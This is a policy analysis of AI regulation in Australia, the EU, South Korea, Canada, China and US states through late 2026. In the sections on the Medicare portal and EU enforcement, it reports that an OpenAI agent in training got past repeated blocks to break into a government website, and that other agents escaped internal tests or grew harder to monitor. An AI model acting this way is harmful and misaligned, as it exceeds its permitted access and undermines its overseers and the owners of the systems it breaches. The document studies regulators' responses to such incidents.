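Anthony Albanese's Labor government, in office since 2022, proposed mandatory AI rules in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and promised a different set in November 2026. A change of governing party can't explain either reversal, so other causes are easier to see in Australia than in the United States.

### Ed Husic's guardrails

In 2023 Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, consulted the public and businesses about AI. In January 2024 he announced that the government was considering "mandatory guardrails", binding requirements for AI in settings where harm could be hard to reverse. According to Manufacturers' Monthly, these might include testing before and after release, openness about models and their data, and training or certification for the people responsible. Low-risk uses would continue largely unimpeded.

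In September 2024 Husic published a proposals paper. *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (Husic, 2024) lists the paper's main elements as a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and three ways to make them binding. The government could add the guardrails to existing laws, pass a framework law that adapted existing ones, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy. Husic released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day so that businesses could prepare for the mandatory version.

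A Senate inquiry recommended the proposal's third option that November, and ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* reports that the senators wanted the law to name large language models as high-risk. A House of Representatives committee then recommended treating AI used in employment decisions as high-risk too.

Business groups were much less keen on the workplace recommendations. IDM's *AI in the Workplace* reports that the Business Council of Australia accepted the need for "sensible guardrails" but warned of "duplicative regulations", while the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry called the committee's report "unbalanced and impractical". Unions welcomed the report. Rules about high-risk uses would have applied to many ordinary Australian employers as well as AI companies, so the rules had many potential domestic opponents.

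### A new minister and the National AI Plan

After Labor won a second term in May 2025, Tim Ayres replaced Husic. Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in an article republished by IDM that the guardrails proposal "evaporated" with the change of minister. Because Albanese remained prime minister, the new minister's own views are a plausible reason the proposal was dropped, but the government also received new economic advice before it announced a decision.

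The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report in August 2025. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reports that the Commission wanted ministers to pause work on the guardrails and adopt AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. The Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy and 4.3% to labour productivity over a decade. These figures don't measure what the guardrails would cost. Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* reports that the Commission also recommended reviewing existing rules for gaps.

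In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, its submission on the interim report, the Law Council of Australia, a lawyers' organisation, agreed that AI-specific law should be a last resort. It supported the review but wanted work on the guardrails to continue rather than pause. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported that by 20 August the government was preparing to drop the idea of an AI act and that Labor's members of Parliament were split.

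The National AI Plan settled the matter on 2 December 2025. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the Plan's chapter on risk, the government gave several reasons for relying on existing law:

- Most Australian laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection are technology-neutral, so they can already apply to AI.
- Existing regulators know their own sectors and can respond flexibly as the technology changes.
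- Businesses would have the confidence to adopt AI, while the government could still pass targeted laws against particular harms.

The chapter cites a Treasury review, which found that consumers had the same protection when buying AI products as when buying other goods. It does not cite the Productivity Commission, whose final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), went to the Treasurer eight days after the Plan came out. Only the Commission's interim advice could have influenced ministers, and it probably did, given how closely the Plan matched it. In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, the minister, Ayres, denied that fear of scaring off investors was the main reason.

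Fraser's strongest criticism was that the government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate, and that the Plan did not mention the contradiction. Ministers can reasonably change their minds, but they did not explain which earlier finding had been wrong. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* called relying on existing laws a "structural gamble", because some risks involve privacy, employment, competition and national security at once.

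In February 2026 the government also scrapped an AI expert body that, according to Fraser, it had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up. In March it finally answered the Senate inquiry, again relying on existing laws and stating that its new AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator" (Australian Government, 2026). It discussed the recommendation for a dedicated AI law together with about ten others and never explicitly rejected it.

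### What moved before the breach became known

The government changed direction again on 15 July 2026. In a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He established an Office of AI in his department that day to coordinate their design, and aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

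The binding parts were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Artists would keep control over whether AI companies could train on their work. Albanese did not mention testing frontier models or reporting incidents, and he warned that trying to legislate for every risk could reduce investment in Australia.

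When an interviewer asked whether Husic had been right after all, Ayres replied that the prime minister had announced "Australian standards, for large data centres". Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, likewise thought the government had chosen softer standards over mandatory AI guardrails.

Five days later, ministers published five AI safety priorities. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes one of them, a "digital duty of care", which would make companies design their products for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. The other four were privacy, workplace safety, consumer protection and the government's own automated decisions. Fraser pointed out that most were old promises. The government had committed to the duty of care in late 2024, and a public inquiry had recommended rules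 for automated decisions in July 2023.

Pressure also came from outside the government. The independent MP Kate Chaney was already calling for faster action on the duty of care in *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). On 20 August the government backed an opposition proposal for a joint select committee on AI, with members from both houses (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

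### The Medicare portal

Nobody in the government knew during those weeks that an OpenAI agent had already broken into one of its websites. On 18 June 2026 the agent, an experimental model that OpenAI was still training, entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, which provides figures on Australia's public health insurance. The site blocked it several times before it got in, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. It reached non-public files and could write data to an internal server. As far as was known in November, it took no personal information.

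The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September through a generic inbox that officials check once a day. The inbox detail was embarrassing, but daily checks could explain only a day or so of the roughly three-month delay. Albanese told Sam Altman that the company had taken too long, and OpenAI apologised.

According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report, part of the delay occurred because OpenAI was slow to identify the problem. A legal deadline for notifying the government would not have shortened that part, because a developer must first monitor its models well enough to notice what they have done.

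The joint select committee questioned OpenAI at a hearing in October. Several Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted. But in answer to a later question from Chaney, the Australian Federal Police told the committee that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", yet the police statement implies that no government agency had formally reported it as a crime. It was also unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

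### The rapid review and the announcement of 10 November

The prime minister's department led the rapid review of the incident, and the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations in full. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), one recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents involving AI agents and of "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

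The review also suggested two changes to criminal law. One would introduce criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would create a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which behaves harmfully, if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Hacking offences are usually written for people who intend to gain access, so they fit poorly when an AI agent breaks in without instructions. The second change would let prosecutors focus on the company's precautions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

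The government published the recommendations but not the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed Australia had very good cyber defences. Outsiders could not check his claim, and in October officials had taken down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

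On the day the recommendations came out, 10 November, Albanese and three of his ministers announced that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have six legal duties:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of their models.
4. Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
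5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman, all six duties correspond to recommendations in a letter the joint select committee had sent to Albanese on 12 October. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed the letter, so Albanese had some protection against an opposition campaign on the issue.

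The government left most of the difficult details for later. It gave no starting date, no penalty amounts and no threshold for which companies the law would cover. It described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Taken literally, this means the law would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as better ones appeared. Piper Alderman also found it unclear what an independent evaluation would involve, which incidents companies would have to report and how quickly, and whether directors could be personally penalised.

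The timetable also remained uncertain. UA.News reported in October that the government had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026. By 10 November, the government expected only to publish further details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the bill in 2027.

### The joint committee's 46 recommendations

The committee's final report answered some of those questions. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that its 46 recommendations cover much more than frontier safety:

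- **Frontier developers:** active risk monitoring, clear deadlines for incident reports, and independent evaluation and auditing.
- **Oversight:** a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and more money for the AI Safety Institute.
- **Infrastructure:** a licensing system for facilities such as large data centres, with national standards on power, water and location.
- **Access:** early access to models for Australian agencies when a company trains them in the country.
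- **Copyright:** a way to pay Australian creators when companies train models on their work in Australia, and more openness about training data.
- **AI in use:** accountability for what AI agents do, and attention to chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice.

The committee favoured embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", close to what Charnock and colleagues propose. Companies that train abroad could instead meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Many developers would probably do this, since the government is still trying to persuade them to train in Australia. The requirement's value would therefore depend partly on bodies such as the British and American institutes, which cannot compel a developer to cooperate. An Australian regulator would need the power to reject a foreign evaluation that was too limited.

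The committee also wanted to extend "limited-use protections", under which regulators could not use information that a company had been required to report to penalise that company, but could still investigate independently. The protections should make companies more candid, but regulators may struggle to find separate evidence if the only record of an incident is in the developer's own logs. The government had agreed to explore similar protections after the rapid review, but left them out of its list of duties.

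Senator Pocock dissented on copyright. The majority's scheme focused on payment and did not expressly require companies to ask permission first. The senator thought companies should have to ask, and wanted copyright law left unchanged for three years while the government enforced existing protections.

### How much the incident explains

An AP report carried by Boston 25 News presents the planned regulator as a response to the breach, and the content of the announcement supports this. In July Ayres said the standards were for large data centres, but by November ministers were promising rules for frontier developers on security, evaluation and incident reports. A change of minister might explain the first reversal, but it can't explain the second, because Ayres held the same post throughout.

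But the government had already returned to binding AI law in some form before it heard about the breach. It had chosen the word "mandatory", set up an office to draft the standards and planned a bill for early 2027. The joint committee that proposed the six duties also existed before the disclosure. So when what Birkland calls a focusing event came, ministers could add safety rules to legislation already under way. British ministers had no AI bill in progress when their benefits department was attacked, and they did not propose one afterwards. The comparison is only suggestive, because the British attack was more recent.

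Other events may have contributed. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and the Straits Times article describes worldwide unease after a series of such incidents. Albanese linked the American midterm results to his July argument that AI companies need public consent. Those elections were only a week before his announcement, so they are more likely to have made him confident about the rules than to have shaped them.

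UA.News reports that the government had "previously" planned national standards for both data centres and frontier models, but doesn't say when. If ministers had decided to include frontier models before September, the breach explains much less. On the July evidence, the most likely explanation is that Australia would have had an AI bill in 2027 anyway, and that the breach led the government to add frontier safety to it.

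### Different rules for different companies

The new duties are not Husic's guardrails under another name:

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers and users of AI in high-risk settings | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What brings AI under the rules | Mainly how people use it | How advanced the model is |
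| Main concerns | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Security, serious risks and incidents |
| Position in early December 2026 | Abandoned | Announced, with no bill yet |

The 2024 and 2026 proposals address different problems, though they would have overlapped if the government had followed the Senate inquiry and classed large language models as high-risk. An employer using AI to reject job applicants would have had duties under the 2024 proposal but has none under the 2026 one. The 2024 proposal might not have covered an OpenAI model that attacked a website during training, before it was deployed in a high-risk setting. The first of the 2026 duties covers development as well as deployment.

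The political risks also differ. Husic's rules would have affected many Australian businesses, and some of their representatives resisted similar rules for workplaces. The November duties apply to a few, mostly foreign companies. Albanese's government has therefore become more willing to regulate frontier developers, but not necessarily Australian employers.

Frontier developers still have some influence over the bill. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, and the government believes that training models in Australia would give its agencies more access to them. The joint committee wants to require developers that train models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, early access to them. A developer that objected could train elsewhere and still sell to Australians, but it would then have to meet the six duties.

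## Laws enacted, postponed or withdrawn: the EU, South Korea, Canada, China and US states

Australia's ministers still need Parliament to pass their six proposed duties. The European Union, South Korea, China and several American states already have binding AI rules, but many of their officials have softened those rules without repealing them, by postponing start dates, exempting companies or products, leaving nobody in charge of enforcement, or holding back penalties. Canada's bill lapsed before it could become law.

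### Missing enforcers in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, including "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can fine companies. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain systems before sale.

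*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of EU states' preparations, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany was among the states that missed the deadline, and that consumer groups and regulators there asked the government to appoint somebody. Marcelin found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026.

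The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named | 9 |
| One named, or only a draft law or announcement | 12 |
| None named | 6 (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) |

These governments missed a deadline they had helped to write, possibly because many of them needed a new national law to meet it. Germany's cabinet adopted a draft in February 2026, but both chambers of its parliament still had to approve it. Luxembourg's draft dated from December 2024 and was still a draft 18 months later. Hungary instead used a government decree, and Ireland used a ministerial instrument that gave the job to 15 existing bodies. Euronews (2025) reported that the Irish government considered itself one of the few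 that were fully ready.

Tsebelis's theory of veto players would predict this difference. But Denmark also needed a law, and its law took effect on the day of the deadline, so the need to legislate does not excuse every country that missed it.

All 27 member states had meanwhile identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, a task due by November 2024. This was much easier, because states could mostly list existing institutions, like ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Similarly, American agencies completed one-off paperwork more reliably than continuing duties.

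The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* warns that the Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that names no market surveillance authority. However, IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission failed to deliver its own guidance on time.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

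Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the vote on 16 June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to begin.

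Duties for AI used in areas such as employment, education and border control now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI built into products such as lifts and toys begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities. The second reason is awkward because governments missed their own deadline and then cited the result as a reason to give companies more time. But companies still can't get a product certified if nobody has approved a certifier.

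Officials also had an economic reason for the Omnibus. In the Council's announcement of its final vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The Omnibus was one of ten simplification packages that the Commission had put forward since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The Commission was loosening rules for so many industries that it might have wanted to loosen the AI rules even if the standards had arrived on time.

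The main institutional objection came from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor. In January 2026 they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay short. They also opposed a plan to end registration for systems in high-risk categories that their makers consider harmless. They argued that without registration, companies would have an incentive to claim exemptions they did not deserve.

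The objectors saved parts of the law but did not stop the long delay. Legislators kept the registration duty but simplified it. Companies must still support staff knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure it reaches a sufficient level.

The delay may also let some systems avoid the duties permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. Companies now have 16 more months to start selling a hiring tool, for example, that may never have to comply in its original form. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years, but companies have a reason to avoid the changes that would end it.

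### The case that the standards were not ready

The strongest argument for postponement concerns how European product law works. The AI Act contains broad requirements, such as that a high-risk system be accurate and robust. Private standards bodies turn these into detailed technical standards. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Regulators then start by assuming that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers.

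Without a standard, a company must interpret the law itself and may discover years later that a regulator disagrees. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to reduce this risk, while a small maker of medical software may delay its product. National authorities could also interpret the same vague requirement differently.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures that let them skip the usual final vote if a draft gets a positive result in its public enquiry, and leave the remaining comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "exceptional and temporary". The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee feared it would undermine consensus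 and cause serious unintended consequences.

Even with these measures, the quality management standard was not ready in time. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists its adoption in July 2026 and its legal effect from 14 October, ten weeks after the duties were originally due to apply. Had that date held, companies would have had to build their quality management systems before they could rely on the standard.

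Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group quoted by IAPP, wanted companies to get "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves. This is a fair point, although the industry the group represents has a stake in the matter.

The argument supports some delay more strongly than it supports this one. Following a harmonised standard is optional, so companies could have complied without one, at greater cost. Some duties depend much less on technical standards than others, which is why the data protection bodies suggested separating them. Companies also help write the standards, so if late standards postpone the law, some of the people writing them have a reason not to hurry, although there is no evidence here that anyone deliberately delayed them.

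The Commission's first proposal would have made that incentive worse, because it would have started the rules when standards and other support were available, or at a final cut-off date. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* said the new sequence would help get standards and other tools in place first. A fixed date is more credible, in Kydland and Prescott's sense, but officials have already moved one, and companies may expect them to do it again.

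### Colorado's repeated delays

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Polis published his reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

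Colorado's legislators could not agree on how to improve the law. In a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. Governor Polis could take credit for a pioneering law, reassure companies that it would change, and leave the argument to the legislature. The first fits Mayhew's concept of credit claiming, and the last fits Weaver's concept of blame avoidance.

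Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties would affect many ordinary employers, as the guardrails that Australia dropped in 2025 would have. Duties for a handful of frontier developers have survived better in the EU and Australia. This may be partly because they affect fewer companies, and partly because frontier laws often require documents that the largest developers already produce, whereas an employer would have to start from scratch.

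### Narrower duties in Brussels

The Omnibus also narrowed the EU's high-risk rules. AI built into a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The amended definition makes clear that AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it. This resembles the American agencies' power to decide that their own tools are not high-impact, but the exception for dangerous failures limits how far a company can exploit it.

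Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the separate law on machines by August 2028. For products such as medical devices, the Commission may lift requirements that another law already covers equally well. Whether removing duplicated paperwork makes anyone less safe will depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

The same package made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, while legislators were considering the Omnibus, the Commission opened an investigation into X after such images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators could add the ban quickly because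 they were already considering a bill to amend the AI Act. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window and shows that a deregulatory bill can include a new prohibition if the harm is visible enough.

The ban began on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, so enforcement of the ban is also incomplete in any state without an authority. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when it began.

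### California's veto and its later signature

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended version closely follows SB 53:

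| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the heaviest duties | Model cost over $100 million to train | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No general ban | Forbidden | No general ban |
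| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 has neither requirement, but it protects employees who report dangers.

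In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for ignoring where a model was used and for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this narrow coverage could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only very large models, and its revenue test limits the heaviest duties to even fewer companies.

The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in how much the law requires. Under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous, while SB 53 mainly requires it to disclose how it manages the danger and to follow what it has written. This difference suggests that liability and cost mattered more to Newsom's veto than his veto message implied, though one could defend him by saying that a disclosure law promises less safety and so gives less false reassurance.

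Support and opposition also shifted between SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. Anthropic had criticised an early version and said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic clearly endorsed SB 53, and the other large developers opposed it less openly.

After the veto, Newsom had also asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which he signed, followed that advice, had the support of a leading developer, and imposed no general duty to prevent catastrophe. Any of these could have been enough to win his signature, but because they came together, we can't tell from comparing the two bills which one he needed.

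Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act are easier to interpret because she negotiated them herself before signing. She presented the result as a common benchmark with California. Similar rules do help companies that operate in both states, but New York could have adopted similar forms and deadlines without cutting its maximum fine by 90%. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. The risk to its reputation is probably a stronger deterrent.

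States have since begun to add outside checks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, similar to those proposed in SB 1047, while California's new law on verifiers does not require developers to use one. Legislators who could not pass a strict law at once have therefore made some progress by starting with disclosure, but nobody has restored the general ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous.

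### The Commission's first months with real powers

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could punish a breach. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission could use its powers to investigate and impose fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office had a modest team for this, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

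The timing put officials under pressure from both sides. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems three weeks earlier, and President Trump had just threatened the EU over an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed EU officials on their incidents before making them public.

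A Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but researchers and campaigners wanted more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a public letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The Commission used its powers within four weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set, sent to developers, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies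 that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks.

Officials therefore used the formal power partly on companies that had ignored an informal approach. This is some evidence that legal powers and cooperation can work together, because a company that talks voluntarily may avoid a compulsory request. A company that responds to such a request with incorrect or misleading information can be fined.

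Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wrote that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to ensure compliance, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). She later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those questioned. In the interview reported in *KI-Angriffe*, she suggested that some developers' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

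The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and a November open letter that urged EU leaders to take every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

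By early December, no fine or corrective order under the new powers had become public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts some research, which could give the companies a defence, since their models escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources say officials might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. Lawmakers seem to have thought mainly about models on sale, and the Commission will have to find out whether the Act's wording covers incidents that happened before the models went on sale.

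The Commission has issued no fines in four months, but that is weak evidence that it is reluctant to do so. It must let companies respond first, and courts can overturn a decision that skips this step. The American government acted much faster, forcing Anthropic's Fable offline within days, but it gave Anthropic hardly any explanation. Better evidence will be whether the Commission opens formal cases by early 2027, and whether it demands access to a model when a company's written answer is inadequate.

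### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, three weeks after the president's failed attempt to impose martial law. Although the country was divided, the two main parties had little to disagree about, since both wanted the law and it promised support for the industry as well as imposing duties.

The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and sets duties for "high-impact" uses, such as in health care and hiring. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to respond to accidents. A decree sets the threshold for these systems at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure, and adds other conditions, so these duties probably apply to few models.

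The science ministry then announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, so that companies could prepare. It also planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. A company that ignored its legal duties in 2026 therefore risked little more than official advice.

The end of the grace period will change little for a large developer. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. If a company breaches the safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only for disobeying the order. A small start-up may care about the money, but OpenAI would care more about its relationship with the Korean government, and the same pressure supports voluntary commitments.

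EU officials gave companies more time by postponing the high-risk duties themselves, while South Korean officials kept the duties and postponed the penalties. The Korean approach lets honest companies and regulators practise with the rules, but less careful companies also learn that they can put off complying.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics complained that Parliament could not tell what it was being asked to regulate.

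In September 2023, while a committee was studying the bill, the government launched a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, meant to apply until the law took effect. In January 2025 the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills, including this one, but the voluntary code remained in place.

Mark Carney's government did not bring the bill back. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The government has since preferred agreements with companies, including the one on data centres that it made shortly before signing the Paris Call.

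The Canadian bill lapsed without anyone having to vote against it or explain its defeat. A government attracts much less blame for letting a bill lapse than for repealing a law, so a safety standard is vulnerable in the years before it is enacted. Supporters can attribute the bill's death to the parliamentary calendar, but that doesn't explain why it hasn't been replaced, since a new government could have introduced a better version.

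Uuk reports that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Like Burnham's Manchester Compact, the proposal calls for other countries to agree to stronger oversight than the government has yet imposed at home.

### China's ministerial rules

Chinese officials have regulated AI mainly through rules that ministries and agencies issue under existing laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has led rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and the labelling of AI-generated content. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI that could influence public opinion has had to assess the system's security and register its algorithm. Evaluation is therefore mandatory for these systems, although the tests focus more on political and other forbidden content than on loss of control.

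China narrowed its rules as well. The April 2023 draft on generative AI set its own fines and required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later, replaced those fines with penalties in existing laws, required companies only to take effective steps to improve their data, and exempted systems that the public cannot use.

The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Legislators instead added an article on AI, in force since January 2026, to the Cybersecurity Law. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so a lack of political power can't explain the missing law. Ministries that can already issue binding rules may have little need for a statute. A general law might also have settled questions that leaders wanted to keep open while they promoted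 the industry.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override American state laws, a risk that national governments do not face. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

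Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said publicly. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

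The governors' resistance is better evidence that they value state power than that they want strict AI rules, because even a governor who opposed every AI bill would have a reason to object if the federal government took the decision away from the states. Republicans such as Sanders and DeSantis also had voters who worried about children using chatbots, so they could take a popular position while defending state authority.

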